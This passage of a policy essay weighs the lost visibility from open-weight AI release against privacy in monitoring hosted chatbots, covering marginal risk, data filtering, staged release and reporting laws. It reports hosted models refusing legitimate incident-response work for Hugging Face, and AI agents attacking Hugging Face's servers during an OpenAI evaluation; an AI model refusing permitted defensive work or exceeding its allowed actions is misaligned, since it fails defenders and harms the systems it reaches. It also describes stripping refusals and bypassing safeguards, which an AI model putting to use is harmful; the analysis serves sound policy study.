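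The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. They did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Hardware and skill

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so a person who works entirely offline is further behind than these estimates suggest. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a common way to shrink a model, its weights would take up about 375 gigabytes, while a MacBook Pro has at most 128 gigabytes of memory. People can rent bigger machines, but then a company has some visibility into their use.

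But smaller models are improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that would run on that MacBook Pro. The best model's score on a general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, though the computer's maximum memory stayed the same. A model that scored 46 takes up only 15 gigabytes, so it could run on a much cheaper machine. The scores are for uncompressed versions, and the compressed ones that fit on a laptop typically do slightly worse.

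Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

Both limits are therefore temporary for any given task. A scammer who finds local models too clumsy this year may find them adequate next year, so the share of misusers who move offline could rise even if they become no more cautious.

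Removing a model's refusals takes less skill than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it was once a job for a senior employee at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it.

Making good use of the answers is still harder. According to Lawfare, criminals could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole hacking campaign, but such models were speeding up experts' work. An expert can correct a weak model's wrong answer, which a beginner may not recognise.

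### What providers would stop learning

The model of lost interventions leaves out what providers learn from the people they catch. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection. Anthropic learned of the method because the group was using Claude, and could then warn defenders that recognising known malware is no longer enough.

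Anthropic can also track trends in misuse. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every type it investigated, including people working alone, using the same automated approach as the state-sponsored group described earlier.

A provider can learn a method without seeing everyone who uses it. If 800 of 1,000 hackers switched to offline models, the provider could probably still learn the common techniques from the other 200. The loss would be much worse if the 800 included most of the people who invent new techniques, which seems likely if skilled hackers are more cautious and better able to run their own models.

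A provider's statistics could also become misleading when misuse moves offline. Anthropic would ban fewer hackers if hacking with AI became less common or if hackers switched to local models, and it might not be able to tell from its own records which had happened.

Other sources could restore part of the lost visibility. OALABS learned how the hacker with 14 victims operated by examining a copy of his files, which were on a compromised computer he was using to launch attacks. Similar files could reveal how someone used a local model, though usually only after an attack.

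### Whose misuse becomes hardest to see

A lost intervention by a provider matters less if someone else would have stopped the crime. If all 320 lost interventions in the high case concerned scams, and banks, recipients or messaging companies would have stopped 90% of those scams anyway, 32 more scams would go ahead. If all 320 concerned poisonings, and other people would have stopped only 5% of them, 304 more poisonings would go ahead.

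The loss is therefore greatest for a capable, careful person who works alone on a harm with few outward signs. They can set up a local model and correct its mistakes, so they don't need a hosted service or advice from an expert who might become suspicious. They have no accomplice who might talk to the police, and they don't boast in chat rooms or send the results to strangers, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did. If they can also easily get what they need, there may be nothing to notice before the harm occurs.

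A hosted provider might have missed this person too, which is why so few interventions were lost in the example with 200 careful people. But it is hard to get expert help without explaining the problem, and even the secretive toxin researcher described earlier was open with Claude. For someone like that, the conversation with a hosted model may be the only warning anyone could have had.

There are probably far fewer such people than scammers, so they would make up a small part of any count of lost interventions. But that count gives equal weight to a stolen credit card and an engineered virus, and one missed virus could do more harm than all the other missed cases combined.

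## Should the loss of visibility count against releasing model weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its view of how people use the model. People who want developers to be more cautious often argue in three steps:

1. Monitoring a hosted model catches some serious misuse.
2. Nobody can monitor or recall a model once its weights are public.
3. Releasing the weights therefore gives up a safeguard permanently.

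*Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people who work on biosecurity policy, makes much the same argument. It adds that users can train a downloaded model on specialised material, such as virology protocols.

The argument is mostly right about the facts, but it doesn't show how much the lost safeguard is worth, which depends on the model and on what people can already download.

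### Does release give up a safeguard for good?

Monitoring catches some serious misuse. Anthropic found the rocket developers in Yemen and the chikungunya platform because they used Claude. But without a published detection rate, outsiders can't tell whether monitoring catches most serious misuse or very little of it.

Limited monitoring is still possible after a model's weights are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies hosting open-weight models know which ones their customers use, so a developer could ask them to look for misuse.

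*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that developers examine the modified versions of their models that people publish, or study misuse of similar hosted models for clues about what people do with downloaded ones. These indirect methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but they wouldn't identify someone running a model at home.

Open-weight models are even harder to recall. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Hugging Face could delete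 the model from its site, but people who already have copies could keep using and sharing them.

A developer can publish its model's weights later if it withholds them now, but it can't take them back once they are published. That is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear. How long the harm lasts will vary, though. A model good at finding today's software flaws becomes less dangerous as companies fix them, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

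The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that there is still a safeguard to lose. If people can already download an equally capable model, anyone who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring can use that one.

### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models, web search and other technologies already allow. They propose six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

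1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies with this list and found six incomplete. For example, a study might show that a model could write a convincing scam email, without addressing whether spam filters would stop it.

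Kapoor and colleagues also made two provisional analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models can learn to depict a specific person, non-experts can use them, and many run on a laptop or phone.

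For visibility, the result of the test depends on what a person using a local model would otherwise have used. If the alternative was Google, society loses little chance of preventing a crime, though police lose a possible record. The loss is larger if the alternative was a hosted chatbot, and there is none if it was another local model.

A developer that wants to publish its weights can choose the comparison that makes the release look safest. More fundamentally, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

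### Small steps and a moving comparison

Suppose ten developers, one after another, each release a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds little. After the tenth release, the most dangerous available model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as it was at the start, without anyone having decided that this increase was acceptable.

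Something like this is happening with hacking. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as closing in on the American ones.

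The verdict of low marginal risk for finding software flaws is now outdated for the same reason. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search for flaws with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools. Epoch AI's Firefox tests have since shown how capable open-weight models have become. The six steps are still useful, but someone has to repeat them for each new generation of models.

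An absolute limit would help with the problem of small steps, because a developer would ask whether its model is too dangerous to publish at all, as well as whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, recommend considering both, although they relied partly on marginal risk to support a release by their employer, OpenAI. Tse and colleagues would set the limit lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since the provider of a hosted model can still restrict access and ban users.

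An absolute limit on releasing weights becomes hard to defend once a competitor has crossed it. A developer that then keeps its own weights private loses the benefits of release and protects almost nobody, unless its restraint leads other developers to hold back or a law binds them all. Much of the disagreement about open-weight models is over whether such restraint spreads, and there is little evidence either way.

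### When one missed case could kill thousands

The value of monitoring depends on how many interventions would be lost without it and how much harm each would have prevented. Two invented examples show how widely that value can vary.

In the first case, a developer releases a weak model that can answer the household poison question. Many downloadable models and library books can already answer it. The release might lead two would-be poisoners a year to use a local model instead of a hosted one. If the hosted provider would have stopped one in 20, the release causes an average of 0.1 additional deaths a year.

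In the second, a developer releases the first open-weight model that could help a skilled person create a pathogen capable of killing 10,000 people. Each year there is a one in 500 chance that someone would succeed with its help, and a hosted provider would have stopped one in four such people. The loss of monitoring then causes an average of five deaths a year. If the pathogen could kill a million people, the average is 500.

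One in four may be too high, since Anthropic's biology cases show how hard it is to tell dangerous research from legitimate research. But even if a provider would have stopped only one in 100, the loss would be 20 lives a year for the pathogen that could kill a million, so poor monitoring can be worth keeping when the possible harm is this large.

These figures cover only the loss of monitoring. Releasing the pathogen model would also let people remove its refusals. For beginners, that probably matters more than the loss of monitoring, because a hosted model with good safeguards wouldn't have helped them. A hosted model may help experts, though, because their work looks legitimate, so the provider's records may be the only protection.

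The loss of visibility should count very little against releasing a model that is no more capable than those already available, but it should count heavily against releasing the first model that gives real help with killing large numbers of people. Hacking is a harder case, because releasing a model that helps attackers also helps the people who fix security flaws.

### The benefits of use that nobody watches

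Most people who want privacy have nothing criminal to hide. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and a person may not want to tell one about an embarrassing illness or a violent partner. A locally run model lets them get help without trusting a provider's retention policy or worrying about a court order like the one that required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs.

Researchers need the weights themselves. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that scientists had to study open-weight models directly to learn how shallow refusals are and that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove them. Published weights also let researchers repeat old experiments after a company retires its hosted models.

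Independence from the provider matters to businesses and governments. A company that builds its product on a hosted model can lose access if the provider changes its prices or rules, or decides to stop serving the company.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, argues that customers can get most of these benefits by modifying a model that stays on a provider's servers, where the provider can watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company sells such a service, called Tinker. This arrangement might satisfy many researchers and businesses, but not a hospital that can't send its records off site.

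### How Hugging Face investigated its own breach

The best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of the company's servers. Over a weekend, they stole login credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish.

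The company wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Its staff first tried hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would usually take days, and staff didn't have to send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

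The defenders relied on a model that anyone can download. At first Hugging Face didn't know which model the attackers had used, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its own models. The attack therefore came from inside a company that keeps its best models private.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no provider controls, but the obstacle was the hosted models' refusals, not monitoring. A provider could fix that by verifying security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for some work, though verification wouldn't have kept the credentials in-house. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* lists confidentiality among the main reasons forensic examiners use local models, along with lower costs and freedom from content restrictions.

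Both sources have a stake in open-weight models, since Hugging Face depends on them and DeGrazia teaches a course on using them. Hugging Face wrote, however, that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

### Testing the model an attacker would build

If nobody can monitor how a model is used after release, most of the safety work has to happen beforehand. One approach is to test the worst version an attacker could make, with its refusals removed.

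Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify the model but couldn't build an equally good one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

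For biology, the researchers let the model search the web and trained it on expert questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, and of other companies' open-weight models.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web search. The hacking training barely helped. In simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 ever completed an attack without hints.

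OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified versions of gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level either. OpenAI then released the model.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, but Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses. Their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. They also didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data.

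The test also covers only the methods and tools available at the time. Attackers may have better ones in two years, and the weights will still be available. OpenAI chose the attacker, the tests and the pass mark, and it wanted to release the model. Thinking Machines ran a similar test before releasing its Inkling models and used four outside organisations for other checks, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

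### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen can't reveal how, even if no one is monitoring its use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning such information by filtering its training text. They tested this with published biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless.

Their filter searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded any document containing at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the suspicious documents and put the harmless ones back into the training text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

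They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. On the harder type of question, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge seemed unaffected. The filtered models were also resistant when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail within a few hundred rounds.

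That is a big improvement, but it wouldn't stop a serious attacker for long, since the 10,000 rounds took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle, because the material they used, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, helped prevent this, but no defence stopped an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

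Filtering is therefore likely to be most effective against beginners, who don't know which papers to supply. The toxin researcher from Anthropic's cases would have known. Misuse by such experts is also the hardest to detect, and filtering would prevent little of the misuse that monitoring might have caught.

Filtering training data may not work for every kind of danger. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. They doubt that it can separate the knowledge needed to attack computers from the knowledge needed to defend them, because the two overlap so much.

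Newer research is encouraging, but the models tested were small. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while training a model with 1 billion parameters. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as restoring it after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering worked better on larger language models, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 is more than 400 times that size.

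### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release uses monitoring while it is still possible. Thinking Machines describes first giving trusted defenders access to a hosted model. Vetted defenders can then adapt it, safety researchers can study its internal workings, and the public can use it under monitoring. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports doing so.

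On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws, for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release.

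The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI, presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. The delay probably gave some projects time to fix their flaws. But two weeks is short compared with the weeks or months providers have taken to notice misuse on their own services. The delay also did not make the model's safeguards durable, since Anthropic's researchers bypassed them with simple techniques.

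Staged release works better for hacking risks than for biological ones, because defenders with early access to a hacking model can use it to fix software before attackers get it. Defenders can't remove people's vulnerability to disease in two weeks, so a head start would have to be long enough to develop vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders.

### How governments treat open weights

American policy has favoured open-weight models for several years. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government collect evidence about the models' risks rather than restrict the publication of weights. The NTIA did not propose monitoring the people who use the models, and it left room for restrictions later if specific risks justified them.

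The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan went further and treated open-weight models as a strategic asset that could become a global standard. But OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that an executive order in June 2026 created classified tests of the most capable models' hacking abilities and a nominally voluntary government review before release. The order ruled out compulsory licences, but within weeks the government had used the review to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

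The US government's AI risk review apparently doesn't cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) calls this short-sighted in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, because these models can cause the same kinds of harm as the models the review covers. Opponents reply that reviewing open-weight models would be pointless because users can remove their safeguards, and that a ban on a model that failed the review would be unenforceable because copies spread around the world in minutes.

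MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models. This isn't very convincing, because a provider can notice the attempt and close the account. A better answer is that reviewers could test a deliberately modified version of an open model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy compares enforcing a ban to gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. The comparison is imperfect because people can copy model weights for free, unlike guns. But MacCarthy is right that the government could enforce a ban against Hugging Face and the big American cloud companies, and the largest models are hard to run without cloud services. A ban would therefore inconvenience many people, though probably not a capable group that had its own hardware and had already downloaded a copy.

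Timing matters because a review before release could prevent a dangerous model from spreading, while a ban afterwards could only slow it down. Reviewing hosted models but exempting open-weight ones applies the most scrutiny where mistakes are easiest to correct. OpenMined also cites reports that the government's pressure on providers is pushing some developers towards open-weight models, which nobody can order them to switch off.

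The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing certain technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model, and must not charge for it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

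These exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, order corrections and impose fines. But fines can't undo downloads, and developers can't report incidents they have no way of seeing, so the law will have to limit misuse of open-weight models mainly before they are released.

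China may soon control the export of some models. On October 16, 2026, the government published draft controls covering 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer foreigners access through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get a simpler licensing process.

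China's commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, though protecting the country's technological lead may be another. The draft would make it easier for a Chinese company to sell access to a restricted model it hosts than to send the model abroad. Foreign users would then be sending their questions to a provider that can see them.

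## What monitoring is justified where monitoring is possible?

Companies that host AI models have to decide how long to keep conversations, how much to learn about their customers, and when to tell someone else what a customer has typed. Stricter choices catch more misuse, but they mostly affect innocent people because so few users are planning a serious crime.

### What US law already allows

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), which includes the Stored Communications Act, restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025, Institute for Law and AI) explains that the law's exceptions are broad. A provider may examine communications with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. It may also give them to police who have the right legal authority, or volunteer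 them in the life-threatening emergencies described earlier.

Consent is the weakest of these grounds. Companies usually claim to get it through their privacy policies, but lawyers often question whether that is enough. Lawsuits accusing businesses of illegally intercepting chatbot conversations rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026).

A law that required monitoring would face a harder test under the Fourth Amendment. The nearest precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But people tell chatbots far more than they tell banks, so de Mello Barreto thinks courts might reject blanket monitoring. A safer law would cover only specific signs of catastrophic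 misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons. It would also set deadlines for deleting the data and limit how police could use it.

That analysis, which predates the *Chatrie* ruling, treated people's voluntary use of chatbots as the weakest point in the case for privacy. *Chatrie* has made that objection easier to answer, so a law requiring providers to keep every chat would probably be more vulnerable to legal challenge now.

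### How long to keep conversations

Longer retention helps a provider connect requests made far apart. Thirty days of records would cover the two requests about Sanae Takaichi, but only part of a project as long as the Russian attack drone work, which may have run for three and a half months.

The privacy risk rises in proportion to the retention period. A provider that keeps chats for 60 days holds twice as many at any moment as one that keeps them for 30, and a thief or a court order could expose them all.

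Keeping ordinary chats briefly and flagged ones longer is a reasonable compromise, and Anthropic does this on its consumer plans. But in the earlier hypothetical example about violence, 99.9% of the users the classifier flagged were innocent, so almost all the chats kept longer would be theirs. A provider could avoid most of this extra retention by returning a chat to the ordinary deletion schedule as soon as a reviewer dismisses the flag.

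### Who should get zero data retention?

Scientists using the chikungunya platform continued to access Claude through partners that stored no data. Because of gaps like this, Anthropic wants to restrict zero data retention for its most capable models, but many customers in regulated industries want to keep that option.

How much monitoring is justified depends largely on who the customer is. A hospital knows which doctor typed a request and can keep its own log. A reseller may not know who its users are, so it has a much weaker claim to zero data retention unless it identifies them and keeps records itself.

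Anthropic's alternative stores monitoring data with the customer and sends flags to the customer's staff. This should work well against a rogue employee at a bank, but it wouldn't work against a customer like the chikungunya platform, because the people receiving the flags would be the ones running the operation.

### When to check who the customer is

Identity checks would make bans harder to evade. Jesse Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first, and a producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts. A verified name would also save police time after a referral.

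Identity checks would do little about stolen access, because checking the owner's passport wouldn't reveal that somebody else was using the key. One criminal in Anthropic's September cases downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside.

People with a good reason to stay anonymous would lose most. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband may not want her name attached to the question. A database that linked passports to intimate conversations would also attract thieves.

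Age checks can be less intrusive. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge killings, would require some services to check users' ages and then destroy the personal information collected for the check. That protects users, but it also means an age check couldn't help a company recognise someone it had banned.

Identity checks are easier to justify for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary chat. In a trusted-access scheme, the provider checks who a customer is, where they work and what they need, and then unlocks capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. In return, the customer accepts closer monitoring and can lose access. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals is one example.

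Besides preventing needless refusals, such a scheme could reduce false alarms, because a provider that knows a customer tests networks for a living has less reason to investigate each request for attack code.

But a provider can verify someone's employer without learning their intentions. The chikungunya applicants were apparently scientists, and a corrupt employee of a respected laboratory might qualify for trusted access more easily than an honest independent researcher. Trusted access is also hard to combine with zero data retention, because a provider needs records to hold anyone accountable.

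### Should providers have to tell the police?

Many American states require therapists to warn or protect potential victims. This duty comes from a California case in which a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 that permit it. VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* uses the same case to argue that special knowledge of a danger brings responsibility.

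Lior favours a narrow duty to warn for AI companies, limited to conversations their systems have flagged as dangerous. Lior argues partly that users have weaker guarantees of confidentiality than patients, so a warning breaks fewer promises. This point is not very convincing, since it uses one gap in privacy protection to justify another.

Lior acknowledges considerable practical difficulties. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and in many threatening conversations the user names no victim. A broad duty might also encourage companies to stop looking for threats, because they can't report what they don't know. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but a company could give privacy as its reason for not looking.

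Lawmakers have mostly chosen to send people to crisis services instead of sending the police to them:

| Measure | What it requires if a user threatens to harm others | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | The chatbot stops the conversation and directs the user to a crisis service staffed by humans | In committee in December 2026 |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | The company detects signs of imminent violence and refers the user to mental health services | Takes effect in 2027 |
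| Rhode Island's S 2195 | The company refers the user to a crisis service | Takes effect in 2027 |
| California's AB 1988 | After a second serious warning sign within 72 hours, the chat pauses until a human reviews it | Inactive |

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists Connecticut and Rhode Island among twelve states with laws on chatbots that simulate relationships. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most of the twelve deal with suicide and self-harm, and Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to others. The laws generally exempt business and research tools, so they would miss most of the hackers and weapons developers described earlier.

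No state seems to have added a duty to call the police. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has a code for emergency reporting to law enforcement, but as of August none of the listed bills had that code. The California Assembly bill came closest to forcing a decision. It would have required a moderator to document what to do about the user, but it left the choice to the company's own policy.

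Officials continue to push for tougher rules. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. On December 3, a group of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to stop people from using their services to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

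### What Canada's bill would change

Bill C-34 would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Unlike the standard OpenAI applied to Van Rootselaar, this wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so it could cover an attack eight months away, but also many people who would never attack anyone.

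The guidelines would be advisory, but another clause would let the government make binding regulations about users who express an intention to kill, which might allow it to require reports to the police later.

Companies would also have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for contacting the police, how often they did so and which forces they contacted. But the bill's list doesn't include what the police found when they followed up.

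The bill applies to chatbots that communicate over the internet and have many users or pose a significant risk. The duty to intervene would apply if someone told ChatGPT she planned to poison her husband, but not if she typed the same plan into an ordinary search engine or an offline model on her laptop.

British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that the committee has one day of public testimony left and will turn to amendments in the new year. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, but the government has a majority and doesn't have to accept any.

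### The civil-liberties case

Critics of police referrals worry that police visits could harm the people being visited. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, collects reactions to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure of its referral policy. The novelist John Darnielle replied, "Ah yes involve the police. That'll surely help." Many of the critics argued that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai notes that police had killed a man in a crisis involving a chatbot earlier that year. Al-Sibai also raises the possibility that someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and get officers to raid the enemy's home.

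Others worry about how monitoring affects everyone who knows that someone may read what they write. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes. A new mother frightened by unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby might also decide not to ask for help, although such thoughts are common and rarely lead to violence.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that a company can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without monitoring all the others. Under the Canadian bill, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, but the duty to interrupt would still require some automated check of every message. The check need not be very intrusive, because the model has to process each message anyway and the company could discard the result. It would intrude much more on privacy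 if the company stored the result or showed the chat to an employee.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warns that companies anxious to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026). A chatbot might, for example, refuse to discuss a murder in a novel.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy supports regulating chatbots but opposes making police reports the main remedy. It argues that mandatory reporting would require large-scale surveillance and would apply only once harm was imminent. It would rather make companies assess risks and design safer products from the start.

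OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter amount to about one for every 4.5 million weekly users, so few people face a police visit at present. The low rate doesn't limit the effect on speech, because users don't know which conversations a reviewer will read. Publishing a clear threshold for referrals would reduce that effect, as would a less drastic option than the police. Lior suggests letting users name an emergency contact, though alerting the contact would be a poor choice if they were the person in danger.

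### Should providers warn one another?

A ban by one company doesn't stop someone from opening an account with another. De Mello Barreto therefore sees a need for a central reporting system that alerts other developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created something similar by making developers report AI safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Companies already exchange some warnings, as they did over the chikungunya platform, but only when one company chooses to contact another.

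A shared list of banned users would make each mistake much more damaging, since an innocent person could lose access to every major chatbot. The list's reliability would depend on the offence. In the earlier hypothetical example, almost everyone on the final list of scammers was guilty, but most people on the list for planned violence were innocent. Sharing names might therefore be justified for scams but not for planned violence.

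Companies can avoid much of this problem by sharing methods instead of names. A description of how the Yemen group split up its rocket work could help another provider recognise the same pattern without putting anyone under suspicion. When companies do share names, a sensible minimum would be human review beforehand, an expiry date, and an appeal whose result reaches every company that received the warning.

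### Would stricter monitoring drive people to local models?

If stricter monitoring leads careful offenders to run models at home, a provider could catch fewer people. Suppose it now catches 20% of misusers, and a new rule would raise this to 30% of those who stay. If a fifth of them leave, the provider catches 24% of the original group. If half leave, it catches only 15%. The rule reduces the number caught if more than a third leave.

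That calculation assumes that the misusers who leave are typical. If most of them are careful enough that the provider would have missed them anyway, the provider can lose more than a third of misusers and still gain overall. Innocent users who leave gain privacy but may get worse answers, and nobody will direct them to a crisis service unless the model does.

A good test would compare customers who face a new rule with similar customers who don't. Anthropic's retention requirement of June 2026 allows this comparison because it covers only the most capable models and some customers are temporarily exempt. Anthropic could measure whether the affected customers used Claude less, and a survey could show whether they switched to open-weight models. To learn about offenders, police could record whether the owner of a seized device had used a hosted model before a local one, and look for messages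 explaining the change.

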